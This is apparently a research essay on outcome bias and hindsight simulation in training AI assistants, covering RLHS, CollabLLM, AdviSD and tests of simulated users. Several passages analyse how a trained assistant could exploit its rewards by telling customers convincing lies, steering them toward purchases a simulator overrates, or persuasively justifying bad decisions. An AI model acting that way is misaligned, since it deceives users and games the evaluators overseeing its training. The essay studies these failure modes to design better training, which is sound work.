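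The Colorado Division of Probation Services' *Trust the process not the product* (2019) advises case reviewers to consider what was known at the time before they give feedback. If a staff member relies on a general rule, reviewers should ask how it would apply to other scenarios, in case the person uses it only because it once worked. The advice is a reasonable application of Baron and Hershey's experiments on outcome bias. However, it doesn't draw on a trial that held some staff to account for their process and others for their results, so the brief doesn't show that process accountability leads to better decisions.

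The weakness of process accountability is that people can learn to justify bad decisions convincingly. Training an assistant on evaluators' ratings of its reasoning can teach it to do the same. Outcomes provide a check that doesn't depend on how persuasive the reasoning sounds.

### Language models as evaluators

Many developers now use language models to judge answers. These judges may share the human biases, but the closest tests so far examine only related problems.

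*Lessons from Luck* (2026) studies AI agents that write lessons from past tasks and read them before later ones. The researchers built 256 artificial worlds, each with a recurring task and two tools of known reliability. A scripted earlier run used one of the tools, and the researchers assigned its success or failure regardless of which tool it had used. They tested whether a lesson written from that outcome changed which tool a fresh session of the same model would choose, beyond the effect of seeing the raw outcome. In their exploratory results, some lessons let the earlier run's luck influence the next choice. The study is about how agents learn, but an evaluator that writes feedback after one lucky result could make the same mistake.

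*Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) tests model judges for several biases, including *fallacy oversight*, in which a judge ignores errors in the reasoning and looks only at whether the final answer is correct. This resembles outcome bias because both give credit for a good result reached badly, but in fallacy oversight no chance event comes between the reasoning and the result. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) studies judges that see a score from an earlier evaluation. Neither an explicit warning nor step-by-step reasoning reduced the anchoring effect in the one combination of model and task where the researchers tried them. This finding is a reason to doubt that an instruction in the prompt will make a model disregard an outcome it has just read, although an earlier score is not an outcome.

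A person who has learned the outcome can't unlearn it, but a developer can ask a model to judge the decision in a session that doesn't include the outcome.

### When luck averages out

Outcome bias is an error in judging a single decision. Training uses many decisions, and over many cases luck can cancel. Let $Y$ be the realized benefit to a user with situation $x$ who receives advice $a$:

$$Y = q(x,a) + \varepsilon, \qquad \mathbb{E}[\varepsilon \mid x,a] = 0.$$

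Here $q$ is the expected benefit of the advice and $\varepsilon$ is luck, which by definition averages zero for any given advice. If the developer trains a reward model to predict the recorded values of $Y$ by minimizing squared error, its predictions approach $q$ as the data grow. Evaluators don't have to decide what was foreseeable. The road accident counts against the three-hour advice once, and hundreds of caught flights count in its favor.

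Training on outcomes works only if the score measures the outcome alone. Evaluators should be asked how much the user gained or lost, not whether the advice was good, because they may answer the second question by judging partly the decision and partly the outcome. Users harmed by the advice must not be more likely than others to be missing from the data. There must also be enough cases for the effects of luck to largely average out.

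### Why comparisons can favor the worse advice

The pairwise comparisons used in standard preference training discard the size of the difference between two answers.

Suppose one piece of advice gains the user 1 point nine times in ten and otherwise loses 20. Its expected benefit is

$$0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times (-20) = -1.1.$$

Suppose risky advice yields a small gain 90% of the time and otherwise a loss large enough to make its average negative. A safer answer that always yields 0 is better on average. But if the evaluator sees one outcome from each answer and prefers the larger, the risky advice wins 90% of the comparisons. The Bradley–Terry model then gives it a score $\ln(0.9/0.1) \approx 2.2$ higher than the safe answer. Collecting more comparisons doesn't fix this, and DPO has the same problem because it learns from the same choices. A financial assistant trained this way could learn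 to recommend investments that usually earn a little and occasionally ruin someone.

If luck is equally likely to help or hurt by any given amount, the answer with the higher expected benefit wins the comparison more than half the time. Comparisons can favor the worse answer when risks are lopsided, as when a choice usually brings a small gain but occasionally a large loss. The reverse also happens. Insurance occasionally brings a large gain, but in most years the buyer would have been better off without it.

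### Remedies

One remedy is to show the evaluator several possible outcomes of each answer. A real user has only one, so the others have to come from a simulator or from similar users. If the evaluator compares averages, the risky advice in the example wins only when no loss appears in the sample:

| Outcomes shown for the risky advice | Comparisons it wins |
|---|---|
| 1 | 90% |
| 5 | 59% |
| 7 | 48% |
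| 10 | 35% |
| 20 | 12% |

Seven outcomes are enough to reverse the majority. If the loss occurred once in 1,000 cases, the evaluator would need to see about 700 outcomes to have an even chance of seeing the loss at least once. For risks that rare, it is better to tell the evaluator the probability and size of the loss.

Numerical scores reflect the size of the loss if the scale's range is wide enough. On a five-star scale with 3 as neutral, an evaluator might give 4 stars to the small gain and 1 star to the disaster. The risky advice would then average 3.7 stars and still score higher than the safe answer. To rank the two correctly, the loss has to count for more than nine times as much as the gain. Even with such a scale, estimating the average outcome reliably takes many cases. In this example, the standard deviation of a single outcome is 6.3 points, so with 100 cases the 95% confidence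 interval around −1.1 would run from roughly −2.3 to 0.1. With 400 cases, it would be about −1.7 to −0.5.

Comparing each outcome with those of similar cases removes the luck they share, but not luck that affects only one case. If a tutor's student does badly on an unusually hard exam, the tutor looks better when that student is compared with others who took the same exam. The developer sets the reward to the student's score minus the average score of those who had similar earlier scores.

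Showing evaluators what would have happened with a different answer, as the previous section recommended, helps them measure the benefit of the answer given, but it can distort their judgment of the decision. In another experiment, Baron and Hershey described a man who chose a guaranteed $200 over an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, people rated his choice 15.1 when they learned that the gamble would have paid nothing, and 9.3 when they learned that it would have paid $300. Evaluators should therefore use the alternative outcome when they estimate benefit numerically, but should not see it while they judge the quality of the reasoning.

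Before seeing the result, the evaluator can write down what was knowable when the advice was given and rate the advice on that basis. Baron and Hershey recommend re-analyzing bad outcomes from the decision maker's point of view at the time. Aiyer and colleagues cite 2016 work by Sezer and colleagues in which drawing attention to decision makers' intentions before the evaluation reduced outcome bias.

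The evidence is mixed on whether people can recover their earlier point of view once they know the result. Fischhoff's student participants mostly could not. But in *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, people under hindsight instructions gave the actual outcome a probability of 58.85%, then lowered it to 49.22% when the researchers asked them for a foresight judgment, so the wording of the request may matter. A rating recorded before the rater learns the outcome avoids the problem, and the developer can store it separately from the outcome score.

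### AdviSD, which separates the lesson from the result

Some systems use the outcome to find a mistake but judge the correction by what was known earlier. *ADVISD* (Agrawal, Cui and colleagues, 2026) trains a small language model to advise a larger one, the executor, on tasks that require software tools. The advisor can give advice or stay silent before each of the executor's responses, and only the advisor learns.

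After an imperfect attempt, another model, the reflector, reads the whole record, including the final score. It picks out up to five points where the advice was wrong, missing or unnecessary and suggests a correction for each. Under its prompt, it must judge each correction by the instructions, messages and tool results available before that piece of advice. Later events may reveal a mistake, but the reflector must not treat later facts as available to the advisor or blame the advisor for lacking them. It must also not assume that advice was wrong because the executor ignored it.

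For example, the executor might guess a passenger's identifier and fail to book a flight. "Look up the passenger before booking" is an acceptable correction. A correction that supplies an identifier that appeared only later is unacceptable, because the advisor could not have known it and would learn nothing useful for the next passenger.

A copy of the advisor, the teacher, then receives the correction along with what happened at that step, any failed checks and the final score. The researchers label this material as hindsight in the teacher's prompt and instruct it to advise using only facts from the original conversation. The advisor in training receives that conversation without the hindsight and learns to match the teacher's word probabilities. The researchers rely partly on the reflector and the teacher following their prompts, but they also withhold some information. The reflector never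 receives the full reference solution or user requests that had not yet arrived, and the teacher doesn't receive the full record of the attempt.

The advisor also learns from the outcome, because it is trained on the final score with GRPO. This reinforcement learning method samples several attempts at the same task and rewards each one according to how far it scores above or below the group's average, which is a form of comparison with similar cases.

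AdviSD beat training on outcomes alone by 4.2 to 6.4 percentage points on one set of tasks and 3.9 to 5.1 on another. Most of this gain came from choosing which corrections to learn from. When the advisor learned from all of them, the advantage shrank to between 0.7 and 1.4 points. Agrawal and colleagues did not test a version without the rule against later facts, so that rule's contribution is unknown. The tasks also had automatic checks, which advice to people usually lacks.

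### A rule for choosing

If the evaluator can see everything the assistant knew and is competent to judge its decision, the developer should have the evaluator score the decision before learning the outcome. The developer can then use outcomes to check the scores. If highly rated advice keeps turning out worse than the alternatives, either the record of what the assistant knew is incomplete or the evaluators are overlooking something.

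If the record is poor but there are many comparable cases, the developer should average numerical outcomes. The number of cases needed depends on how rare the losses are. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one loss that occurs with probability $p$, the developer needs about $3/p$ cases, which is 30 for a loss that happens one time in ten and 3,000 for one that happens one time in 1,000. Estimating the average accurately takes many more. When a loss is too rare to appear in the data but large enough to change the ranking, the developer should estimate its probability from other evidence and include it in the score.

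When there are few cases and the record is poor, judging the decision and judging the outcome are both unreliable, so it is safer to leave the example out of training. The exception is advice that contains a claim the developer can show to be false, which should count against the answer even if the customer is happy with the television.

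## Simulating the consequences before the rating

Evaluators can judge outcomes without waiting for them if a simulator generates them first. Liang and colleagues call their version of this *Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation* (RLHS). They first described it in January 2025 for a simulated shop. The version they published in July 2026 also covers restaurant recommendations and advice on online courses.

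### From a conversation to a training example

In the shop, the researchers produce one training example as follows:

1. A simulated customer asks the assistant about three products. The assistant's prompt lists each product's price and features. The customer has an absolute requirement, such as 8K resolution, but can't see the features and in some scenarios can't see the prices either.
2. The customer decides to buy option A, B or C, or nothing. The model playing the customer first reasons in writing, and the researchers then take the option to which it gives the highest probability.
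3. The simulator generates the result, for example that the television displays only 4K.
4. The customer does the same at another shop, which gives the evaluator two conversations and two results to compare. The evaluator picks the shop with the more satisfactory service.
5. The researchers train the assistant on many such choices with PPO or DPO.

To train on immediate feedback instead, the researchers leave out the simulated result. Everything after the rating is ordinary RLHF, so a developer who already trains on comparisons has to change only what the evaluator sees.

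Liang and colleagues trained two small assistants, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, talked to the assistant, made the purchase and gave the feedback. They collected 11,000 comparisons for each assistant and kept 1,000 for validation. Each product has eight features, and its description can list each one as present, absent or unspecified, which allows 3⁸, or 6,561, descriptions, not counting prices. The unspecified features matter because an honest assistant sometimes has to admit that it doesn't know.

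### How much of the outcome to show

With *partial hindsight*, the evaluator receives limited information about what happened, as a real customer would. Someone who buys a television finds out whether it displays 8K but learns nothing about the televisions they didn't buy. With *oracle hindsight*, the evaluator receives all the information, including what the other products were like.

An example from Liang and colleagues shows what partial hindsight can miss. A customer wants the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks but can't see any prices. Options A and B both have adjustable racks, but A costs $950 and B costs $770. The assistant trained with partial hindsight called A the only suitable option, and the customer bought it. The purchase looks like a success because the dishwasher has the racks the assistant promised. Only an evaluator who also sees option B can tell that the customer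 paid $180 too much.

Similarly, an assistant could wrongly tell a customer that nothing in the shop is suitable. The customer would leave without buying, and partial hindsight would not reveal the error. Partial hindsight therefore exposes false claims about the option the user chose, but not about the options they turned down.

In the shop this made little difference on average. On the utility scale described below, the Llama-2-7B assistant reached 0.18 with partial hindsight under both PPO and DPO. With oracle hindsight it reached 0.24 under PPO and 0.23 under DPO. Liang and colleagues conclude that the main problem is evaluators' mistaken predictions, not their limited view. This result may be specific to the shop, where the customer mainly wants to know whether the purchased item has one particular feature, and partial hindsight is enough to show that. A student choosing between two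 courses would learn much less from taking only one of them.

### Foresight value and hindsight value

To compare the two kinds of feedback mathematically, Liang and colleagues first define how much a course of events is worth to the user. Counting steps from the end of the conversation, the user's utility is

$$U = \sum_{t=0}^{N} \gamma^{t}\, u(s_t, a_t).$$

Here $s_t$ is the state of the world at step $t$, $a_t$ is what the user does, and $u$ is the benefit or harm at that step. The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, gives later steps less weight. This sum is called the *hindsight value* when it is calculated for events that have already happened.

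The user leaves the conversation in some state of mind $z$, which includes everything the assistant has led them to believe. Let $EU(s,z)$ be the average utility when the world starts in state $s$ and the user acts on $z$. The *foresight value* averages this over the states that the user thinks possible:

$$V_{\text{foresight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b(\cdot \mid z)}\,[\,EU(s,z)\,].$$

The belief $b$ depends on $z$, so the assistant can raise the foresight value just by making the user more optimistic. The *expected hindsight value* replaces the user's belief with the simulator's belief $w$:

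$$V_{\text{hindsight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim w}\,[\,EU(s,z)\,].$$

The state of mind $z$ is still in this formula because it determines what the user does. But it no longer affects the consequences the evaluator expects from a given action.

### What a convincing lie is worth

In the shop, Liang and colleagues score a customer's utility as 0 if the customer buys nothing and −1 if the customer buys an unsuitable item. A suitable item scores 1 if the customer has no preference about price. Otherwise, its score is the lowest price of any suitable item divided by the price paid, so the $950 dishwasher scores 770/950, or about 0.81. The researchers use this score to measure how well the trained assistant serves customers, but they train the assistant only on the evaluator's choices.

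Suppose none of the televisions displays 8K, but the assistant lies about one of them and makes the customer 90% sure that it does. If it would also be the cheapest suitable television, the foresight value of buying it is

$$0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times (-1) = 0.8.$$

The realized value is −1. An honest assistant would have said that nothing in the shop was suitable, and the customer would have bought nothing and scored 0 by either measure.

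If these values are the scores in the Bradley–Terry model, an evaluator giving immediate feedback prefers the lie to the honest answer in about 69% of comparisons, while one who has seen the result prefers the honest answer in about 73%.

The lie doesn't have to be this convincing. If a customer believes the television is suitable with probability $p$, buying it has a foresight value of $2p - 1$. This is positive when $p$ is above one half, the same threshold above which buying seems better than leaving. So under this scoring rule, any lie convincing enough to sell the television also beats an honest refusal on immediate feedback.

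The rule gives the same score of 0 to a customer who wisely refuses an unsuitable television and to one whom the assistant has frightened away from a suitable one. A developer who wants to penalize excessive caution would have to subtract from the score what the customer could have gained.

### What to keep out of the simulator's prompt

The central argument for RLHS is that the assistant can't exploit a simulator's mistakes if those mistakes don't depend on what the assistant wrote. Liang and colleagues add that the simulator needs only the ability to predict, not good values, so developers could use a capable model without aligning it first.

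The developer has to keep the conversation out of the simulator's prompt, along with anything else that repeats what the assistant said. The customer's explanation for the purchase is easy to overlook. In the shop, the prompt asks the customer to choose an option and explain why, and the misled customer in the 8K example explained that option A met the requirement. Including that explanation would give the simulator the assistant's lie as though it were a fact about the television, so the developer should pass on only the choice. The user's requirements should come from the description the developer wrote before the conversation, because the assistant may have talked the user into wanting something else.

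The paper includes the prompts for the customer's decision and the evaluator's judgment but not the simulator's, so readers can't check how strictly the experiment kept these things separate. Liang and colleagues write in the 2025 version that the system supplies the ground truth about the purchase, and in the later version that the simulator generates it, yet both versions report the same utilities for partial hindsight. If the simulator had the product's real specifications, it had almost nothing to predict, and the main experiment tests the effect of accurate information about outcomes more than tolerance for a simulator's mistakes. The next section covers a separate test with a weaker simulator, which is more informative about that tolerance.

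For some tasks, the developer can't keep the assistant's words out of the simulator's input. If the assistant writes a job application, the simulator has to read it to predict how the employer will react. The assistant can then learn to write whatever the simulator overrates. The independence argument works best for advice, where the user's action comes between the assistant's words and the result.

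A program may be able to replace the simulator when a computer can test the assistant's output. Liang and colleagues give the example of code that fits a curve perfectly to the available data but does badly on new data. An evaluator who sees only the perfect fit will prefer this code, but running it on new data exposes the problem without a model having to simulate the result.

Evidence from a related task also supports separating prediction from judgment. *Code Owns the Simulation, Jev Owns the Evaluation* (2026) studies a model choosing actions in ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks. In one task, the player has to put a clean butter knife in a drawer but is holding a dirty one. The player has to go to the sink first, but going to the drawer is tempting because the task mentions it. When code predicted the result of each action and the model only evaluated the results, the share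 of games solved rose from 31% to 87%. However, the model was choosing actions, not giving feedback for training, and the code could predict the game far more reliably than any simulator can predict a person's life.

### When the user's choice carries the assistant's influence

Even when the simulator doesn't see the conversation, the assistant still influences the result through what the user does. Liang and colleagues allow for this with the condition that the user's state of mind may affect the simulated events only through the user's actions. This influence is necessary, since advice that couldn't change anyone's actions would have no consequences to simulate. But it means the simulator's mistakes can still distort training.

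Consider three simulators, none of which reads the conversation. One has the real specifications. Another reports a television's suitability correctly 80% of the time. The last knows nothing about the individual televisions and assumes that 70% of them are suitable. The table gives the average simulated utility of three conversations:

| Simulator | A lie sells an unsuitable television | Honest advice sells a suitable one | An honest refusal leads to no purchase |
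|---|---|---|---|
| Has the specifications | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Is right 80% of the time | −0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Assumes that 70% are suitable | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |

The simulator that is right 80% of the time does little harm. Its mistakes make the rewards smaller and noisier, but honest advice still gets a higher reward than lying. The simulator that assumes 70% rewards the lie more than the honest refusal. It wasn't given the assistant's claim about 8K, but it overrates the purchase that the claim led to. An assistant trained on its results would learn to sell televisions whether or not they were suitable.

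The covariance formula from the opening section explains the difference: training strengthens a trait of the assistant's answers if the trait correlates positively with the error in the reward. Here the error is $e(a)$, the amount by which the simulator overrates the result of the user's action $a$. If $e$ is the same for every action, it cancels out when the evaluator compares two conversations. But if $e$ is larger for buying than for leaving, training reinforces anything the assistant says to encourage buying, because it correlates with the error.

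The independence argument is therefore correct that the assistant gains nothing by making a given purchase sound better than it is, unless that changes what the customer buys. But the argument doesn't cover the assistant's incentive to steer customers toward purchases that the simulator overrates. For training to be safe, the simulator's errors also have to be similar across the actions the assistant can influence, or small enough not to change how those actions rank.

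RLHS still leaves the assistant less to exploit than immediate feedback does. Every sentence in a conversation can shift an evaluator's forecast, whereas the simulated customer in the shop has only four possible actions. A developer can check the simulator on each one before training starts. With open-ended advice, such as how to handle a dispute with a relative, the user could do too many things for a developer to check them all.

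The assistant can also influence the evaluator, who in RLHS sees both the conversation and the simulated result when judging the service. A charming conversation may make the evaluator more sympathetic even after a bad purchase, and the evaluator may believe false claims that the result doesn't contradict. The developer could reduce this influence by asking a separate evaluator, who hasn't read the conversation, to score only the result. That evaluator couldn't judge whether the assistant was clear or quick, so the developer would have to score those qualities separately.

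### How far ahead to simulate

A simulation has to stop somewhere, and whatever happens to the user afterward doesn't count. Liang and colleagues prove a limit on how much this can matter. Take two versions of an assistant and compare their expected utilities, first over $N$ simulated steps and then over an unlimited future. The two differences can disagree by at most

$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}\,(\bar{u} - \underline{u})}{1-\gamma},$$

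where $\bar{u}$ and $\underline{u}$ are the largest and smallest possible benefits at a single step. The proof is short. At each step after the simulation stops, one version can outdo the other by at most $\bar{u} - \underline{u}$. Discounting these amounts and adding them up from step $N+1$ onward gives the formula.

With $\gamma = 0.9$ and a range of 1, the limit is about 1.09 after 20 steps and 0.046 after 50. For comparison, the largest possible difference between two versions over an unlimited future is 10.

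The theorem extends this limit to the evaluator's choices, assuming they follow the same S-shaped rule as in the Bradley–Terry model. Suppose one course of events is ahead by 1 point when the simulation ends, and the rule gives it a 73% chance of being preferred. An evaluator who could see the whole future would prefer it between 48% and 89% of the time if the simulation had covered 20 steps, and between 72% and 74% if it had covered 50. The 20-step range extends below 50%, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that the evaluator's usual preference after 20 steps is the right one.

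The number of steps needed depends heavily on the discount factor. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the limit after 50 steps is still about 60, and reducing it to 0.046 takes roughly 760 steps. A low discount factor makes short simulations look adequate because it gives late harm little weight. If each step is a day and $\gamma$ is 0.9, a loss 30 days later counts for about 4% of the same loss today. A developer who cares about what happens next month should choose a discount factor that gives those outcomes enough weight, then work out how long the simulation has to be.

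The theorem limits only the error from stopping the simulation early, and it assumes that the simulated steps are correct. In the shop, a single step reveals whether the television is suitable, so stopping early adds almost no error, but the simulator that assumes 70% still rewards the wrong conversation. Simulating more steps can even increase the error if each step builds on the mistakes of the one before.

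The theorem gives hindsight weaker support than Liang and colleagues suggest when they treat ordinary RLHF as the case where $N = 0$. An evaluator giving immediate feedback tries to predict the future, and a good prediction may be more accurate than a short simulation that ignores everything after it ends. The theorem shows that a long, accurate simulation comes close to the ideal, but not that every simulation is better than a prediction.

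### Simulating the rest of the conversation

Another method simulates the later turns of a conversation. *CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) starts from the observation that training on one reply at a time discourages assistants from asking questions. A clarifying question tends to score worse than a complete answer based on guesses, because it doesn't itself solve the user's problem and its benefit appears a few turns later.

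CollabLLM therefore scores a reply by what follows it. After each candidate reply, a simulated user and the assistant continue the conversation for a limited number of turns. The developer does this several times and averages the scores. In Wu and colleagues' experiments, each continuation lasted up to two turns and each reply had three continuations. The score of a conversation is

$$R = \underbrace{S(\text{final answer}, \text{reference})}_{\text{task success}} \;-\; \min(\lambda \cdot \text{tokens},\, 1) \;+\; R_{\text{judge}}.$$

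The first term compares the final answer with a reference, such as the correct solution to a math problem or the article that the user wanted to write. The second subtracts up to 1 point for length, and $\lambda$ sets how quickly the penalty grows. The last is a language model's rating, from 0 to 1, of how engaging and interactive the assistant was.

In one example, a user asked for a program that splits a text file into words. The original assistant wrote the program without asking whether the user wanted lowercase text or wanted common words such as "the" removed, and assumed both. A language model that judged only the immediate replies preferred this one to a reply that asked what the user needed. When the model also saw simulated continuations of two or three turns, it scored the question much higher, because the user's answers led to a correct program.

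CollabLLM handles the problem of independence differently from RLHS. The simulated user must read the whole conversation in order to reply, but the reference answer comes from outside the conversation, so the assistant can't change it. This protects the measure of task success better than a simulator can, though it requires a task with a known answer and doesn't protect the judge's rating.

The reward may encourage the assistant to ask for clarification too often. On a separate set of questions about short stories, the trained assistant asked for clarification on 53% of the ambiguous questions, up from 16%. But the share of clear questions it answered directly fell from 90% to 72%. In a later test with people, one participant complained of having to repeat information.

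The trained assistants beat the original model, even when a prompt told the original to ask questions. Accuracy on difficult math problems rose from 12.5% to 16.5%, and the share of correct programs on programming problems rose from 11% to 13%. In a separate test, 201 people wrote documents with one of three assistants. Wu and colleagues report that participants were 17.6% more satisfied with CollabLLM than with the original model and spent 10.4% less time. These are still immediate ratings, because participants gave them as soon as they had finished the work.

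The main difference between the methods is that CollabLLM simulates only the rest of the conversation, while RLHS simulates what happens after it. A customer who learns the truth only when the television arrives would still be satisfied at the end of a CollabLLM simulation, unless the developer's reference answer said which television was suitable. A developer could combine the methods by simulating the rest of the conversation and then the user's decision and its result.

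*Trajectory-Relative Hindsight Distillation for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies a related idea to agents, using real consequences instead of simulated ones. After an agent acts in a game or an online shop built for testing, a model scores the recorded response twice, once with only the information available beforehand and once with the immediate result added. Because the response is the same both times, any change in its score comes from the result. This works when the result is immediate. For advice whose effects take weeks, a developer would still have to wait for them or simulate them.

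### The cost of another simulated future

In RLHS, simulating the result takes up a small part of the total computing time. Liang and colleagues needed one graphics processor (GPU) to run or fine-tune either assistant, but four to run the larger model that simulated the customer. Generating a full set of comparisons took more than two days, and fine-tuning took another one or two. If the four GPUs ran for two full days, each of the 11,000 comparisons took about one GPU-minute, including two conversations, two decisions and a judgment. Simulating another possible result of the same decision would add only one short call to the simulator and some extra text for the evaluator to read, so it should take a fraction of that minute.

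Another future costs more in CollabLLM, because the models have to write more of the conversation. With $M$ continuations of $w$ turns each, scoring one reply takes up to

$$M\,(2w + 1)$$

model calls. Each turn needs one call for the user's message and one for the assistant's, and each finished continuation needs at least one call to the judge. The settings that Wu and colleagues used come to 15 calls per reply, compared with one for a judge that reads only the reply. One more continuation adds 5 calls. Extending all three continuations by a turn adds 6, and these are the most expensive because the models have to read a longer conversation each time.

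The training set for document writing has 500 conversations with 2,303 turns in total. With only two candidate replies per turn, scoring them all takes 13,818 continuations and up to about 55,000 simulated messages. Wu and colleagues tried continuations of one, two and three turns and chose two as the best balance between quality and computation.

Extra futures reduce the noise in a score only slowly. Going from 3 futures to 12 halves the standard error but raises the number of calls per reply from 15 to 60. A developer with a limited budget can start with a few futures for every reply and add more only where the scores are too close to rank.

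## Checking whether the simulator can be trusted

Running more simulated futures makes a score less noisy, but it can't correct a simulator that is wrong on average. To find that kind of error, a developer has to compare the simulation with what happened to real people.

Hindsight simulation depends on three predictions: what the user does after the conversation, what happens as a result, and how the user feels about it. Let $p(a \mid c)$ be the probability that a user takes action $a$ after conversation $c$, $w(o \mid a)$ the probability that this action leads to outcome $o$, and $v(o)$ the rating the user would give that outcome. The average simulated rating of the conversation is then

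$$\sum_a p(a \mid c) \sum_o w(o \mid a)\, v(o).$$

The developer should test $p$, $w$ and $v$ separately, because their errors can cancel. Suppose simulated customers buy too often, but the simulator also predicts worse outcomes from purchases than really occur. The average rating may look right for today's assistant but become wrong once training changes how often the assistant recommends buying. Errors can also accumulate. If each prediction is right 80% of the time and the mistakes are independent, all three are right in only 51% of cases.

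The tests need held-out cases, meaning real cases that nobody used to build or tune the simulator:

- For the action, give the simulated user a real conversation and compare its choice with what the person did.
- For the result, give the simulator the person's real action and the facts known at the time, but not the conversation, and compare its prediction with the recorded result.
- For the feeling, give the simulated user the real result and compare its rating with the one the person gave afterward.

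Starting each test from real inputs keeps a mistake in one prediction from spoiling the test of the next.

### What the user does

Liang and colleagues ran a small check of this kind for RLHS, using 10 scenarios from their training set. For each scenario, 30 people visited two simulated shops and picked the better one. The model playing the customer agreed with the majority in all 10 scenarios, and its actions matched people's 95% of the time. But with only 10 scenarios, a model that agrees with the majority just 74% of the time would still match all 10 about one time in twenty. Majority voting also hides disagreement, since a 16 to 14 split counts the same as a unanimous choice.

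Customers deciding whether to spend their own money are a harder test. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) used 2,790 conversations between an AI sales agent and customers of a Chinese matchmaking service, 793 of which ended in a payment. At several points in a conversation, a model playing the customer read everything up to that point and wrote the next message. Another model rated the real and simulated messages from 0 (resisting) to 4 (deciding to buy).

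The simulated messages were 0.09 points too keen for customers who eventually paid and 0.40 points too keen for those who did not. Among those who never paid, 25.1% of real messages expressed resistance, compared with 13.5% of simulated ones. Telling the model that it could be uninterested or impatient cut the average bias to a fifth of its original size but left the gap between the two groups almost as large. Chen concludes that the problem was not caused by an oversight in the prompt.

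That conclusion is too strong, because even a perfect simulator would show such a gap. Suppose that after the same conversation, half of customers reply "not now" and never buy, while the other half ask about the price and do buy. Nothing in the conversation shows which reply will follow, so a perfect simulator produces each one half the time. It will seem too keen compared with the customers who didn't buy and too reluctant compared with those who did. Chen's revised prompt produced a similar pattern, with little average bias and a new error on the buyers. A developer should therefore group test cases by what was known before the customer replied, not by what the customer did later.

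The average bias under the ordinary prompt is a problem because an assistant trained on these simulated customers could learn that pressure works better than it does. After a sales pitch, they were considering the purchase 75% of the time, compared with 45% for real customers. But they did not make extra purchases, so the bias may do more harm in methods that score the rest of the conversation than in RLHS, which needs only the final decision.

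### Simulated patients in the Oxford medical trial

Simulated users failed more thoroughly in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, a trial published in *Nature Medicine*. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 UK adults descriptions of a patient's symptoms and asked what care the patient needed and which conditions might be responsible. Three groups each consulted one model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and a control group used whatever they normally would at home. Given the full descriptions directly, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time. People using the models did so less than 34.5% of the time, which was worse than the control group.

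The researchers then replaced the participants with a model playing the patient and ran 300 conversations, 10 for each combination of scenario and assistant. The simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of conversations. If they had outperformed real users by the same amount in every scenario, a developer could subtract the difference and learn which scenarios were dangerous. The researchers tested this by fitting a line that predicts real users' scores in each scenario from simulated patients' scores. A slope of 1 would mean that a scenario 10 points easier for simulated patients was also 10 points easier for real users.

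| Assistant | Slope for choosing the right care | Slope for naming a relevant condition |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.33 ± 0.25 | −0.01 ± 0.34 |
| Llama 3 | 0.31 ± 0.31 | −0.17 ± 0.29 |
| Command R+ | 0.20 ± 0.38 | −0.01 ± 0.51 |

The margins of error are wide because there were only ten scenarios, but all the slopes are well below 1. The simulated patients were also too alike. In 26 of the 30 combinations, either all ten or none chose the right care.

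The transcripts suggest why real people did worse. The researchers read 30 of them and found that in 16, the user's first message left out information the assistant needed. The assistants still mentioned a relevant condition in 66 to 73% of conversations, but many users didn't include it in their answers. A simulated patient has the whole description in its prompt, so it may be better at passing on the details and recognizing the right suggestion.

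Bean and colleagues collected their data in 2024, so newer models might imitate patients better. Their participants were also not ill, and people with real symptoms might behave differently. The trial is still a strong warning for hindsight simulation, because if simulated users are too competent, the simulation will miss the harm done by advice that real users misunderstand.

### More faithful simulated users

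Simulations come closer to reality when a developer can calibrate them to detailed records. *TwinStore* (2026) simulates shopping trips and tests them by training a classifier to tell simulated receipts from real ones. The AUC is the probability that the classifier rates a random simulated receipt as more likely to be simulated than a random real one, so 0.5 is chance. Calibration lowered the AUC from 0.80–0.84 to 0.56–0.62. For comparison, telling a household's earlier receipts from its later ones gave an AUC of 0.52.

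Realistic receipts don't guarantee a realistic response to advice. Repeat purchases made up 73% of real trips but only 56 to 72% of simulated ones. If simulated shoppers try new products too readily, they could make an assistant's recommendations look more influential than they are. *TwinStore* also checked how purchases responded to price changes and found that the effect was within the range measured in the field. That check is more relevant to training, because training changes what users hear and the simulator has to predict how they will respond.

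The format of the question can also distort a simulated choice. *Seeing Like a Shopper* (2026) compares simulated shoppers with purchase records and separates the shoppers' preferences between products from the effects of how the model answers. It cites earlier findings that language models favor particular option labels and tend to prefer the first of two answers. The simulated customer in RLHS chooses among lettered options, so a developer should shuffle which letter goes with each product and check that the customer still picks the same product.

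Simulated users also tend to resemble one generic person. Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Learning User Representations to Improve Simulation Fidelity*, had a model write a description of a user from a conversation, simulate the conversation from that description, compare the simulation with the original, and revise the description. On 700 conversations, a model judge's average score for fidelity rose from 3.41 out of 10 to 4.93 after one revision and 6.10 after ten. The researchers also trained a small model, UserRepGen-4B, to write improved descriptions without repeated simulations. Its descriptions produced more faithful conversations than GPT-5.5's, and the improvement carried over to tasks not in the original conversation.

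These scores measure how closely a simulated user talks and behaves like the original, not whether both would make the same decision. A developer who uses such descriptions should write them from earlier conversations, or they may reveal the choice the simulator is supposed to predict.

### How the user reacts

Simulated users can also object at the right moment for the wrong reason. Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *TellOnce*, built a system that turns a user's corrections of an AI agent into lasting rules, and used simulated users to supply most of the corrections. They checked the simulation on 790 points in five AI researchers' real interactions, where the researchers had corrected the agent at 357 of them. The simulated user objected at 95.3% of the points where the researcher had, and stayed silent at 94.0% of the others. But its correction recovered the researcher's underlying preference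 only 66.8% of the time. Such a simulator may be good enough to give a thumbs-down, but its written feedback would often teach the assistant the wrong lesson.

Corrections may also be far more common in the sample than in ordinary use. If users corrected the agent at only 5% of points and the simulated user's error rates stayed the same, more than half of its objections would be false alarms.

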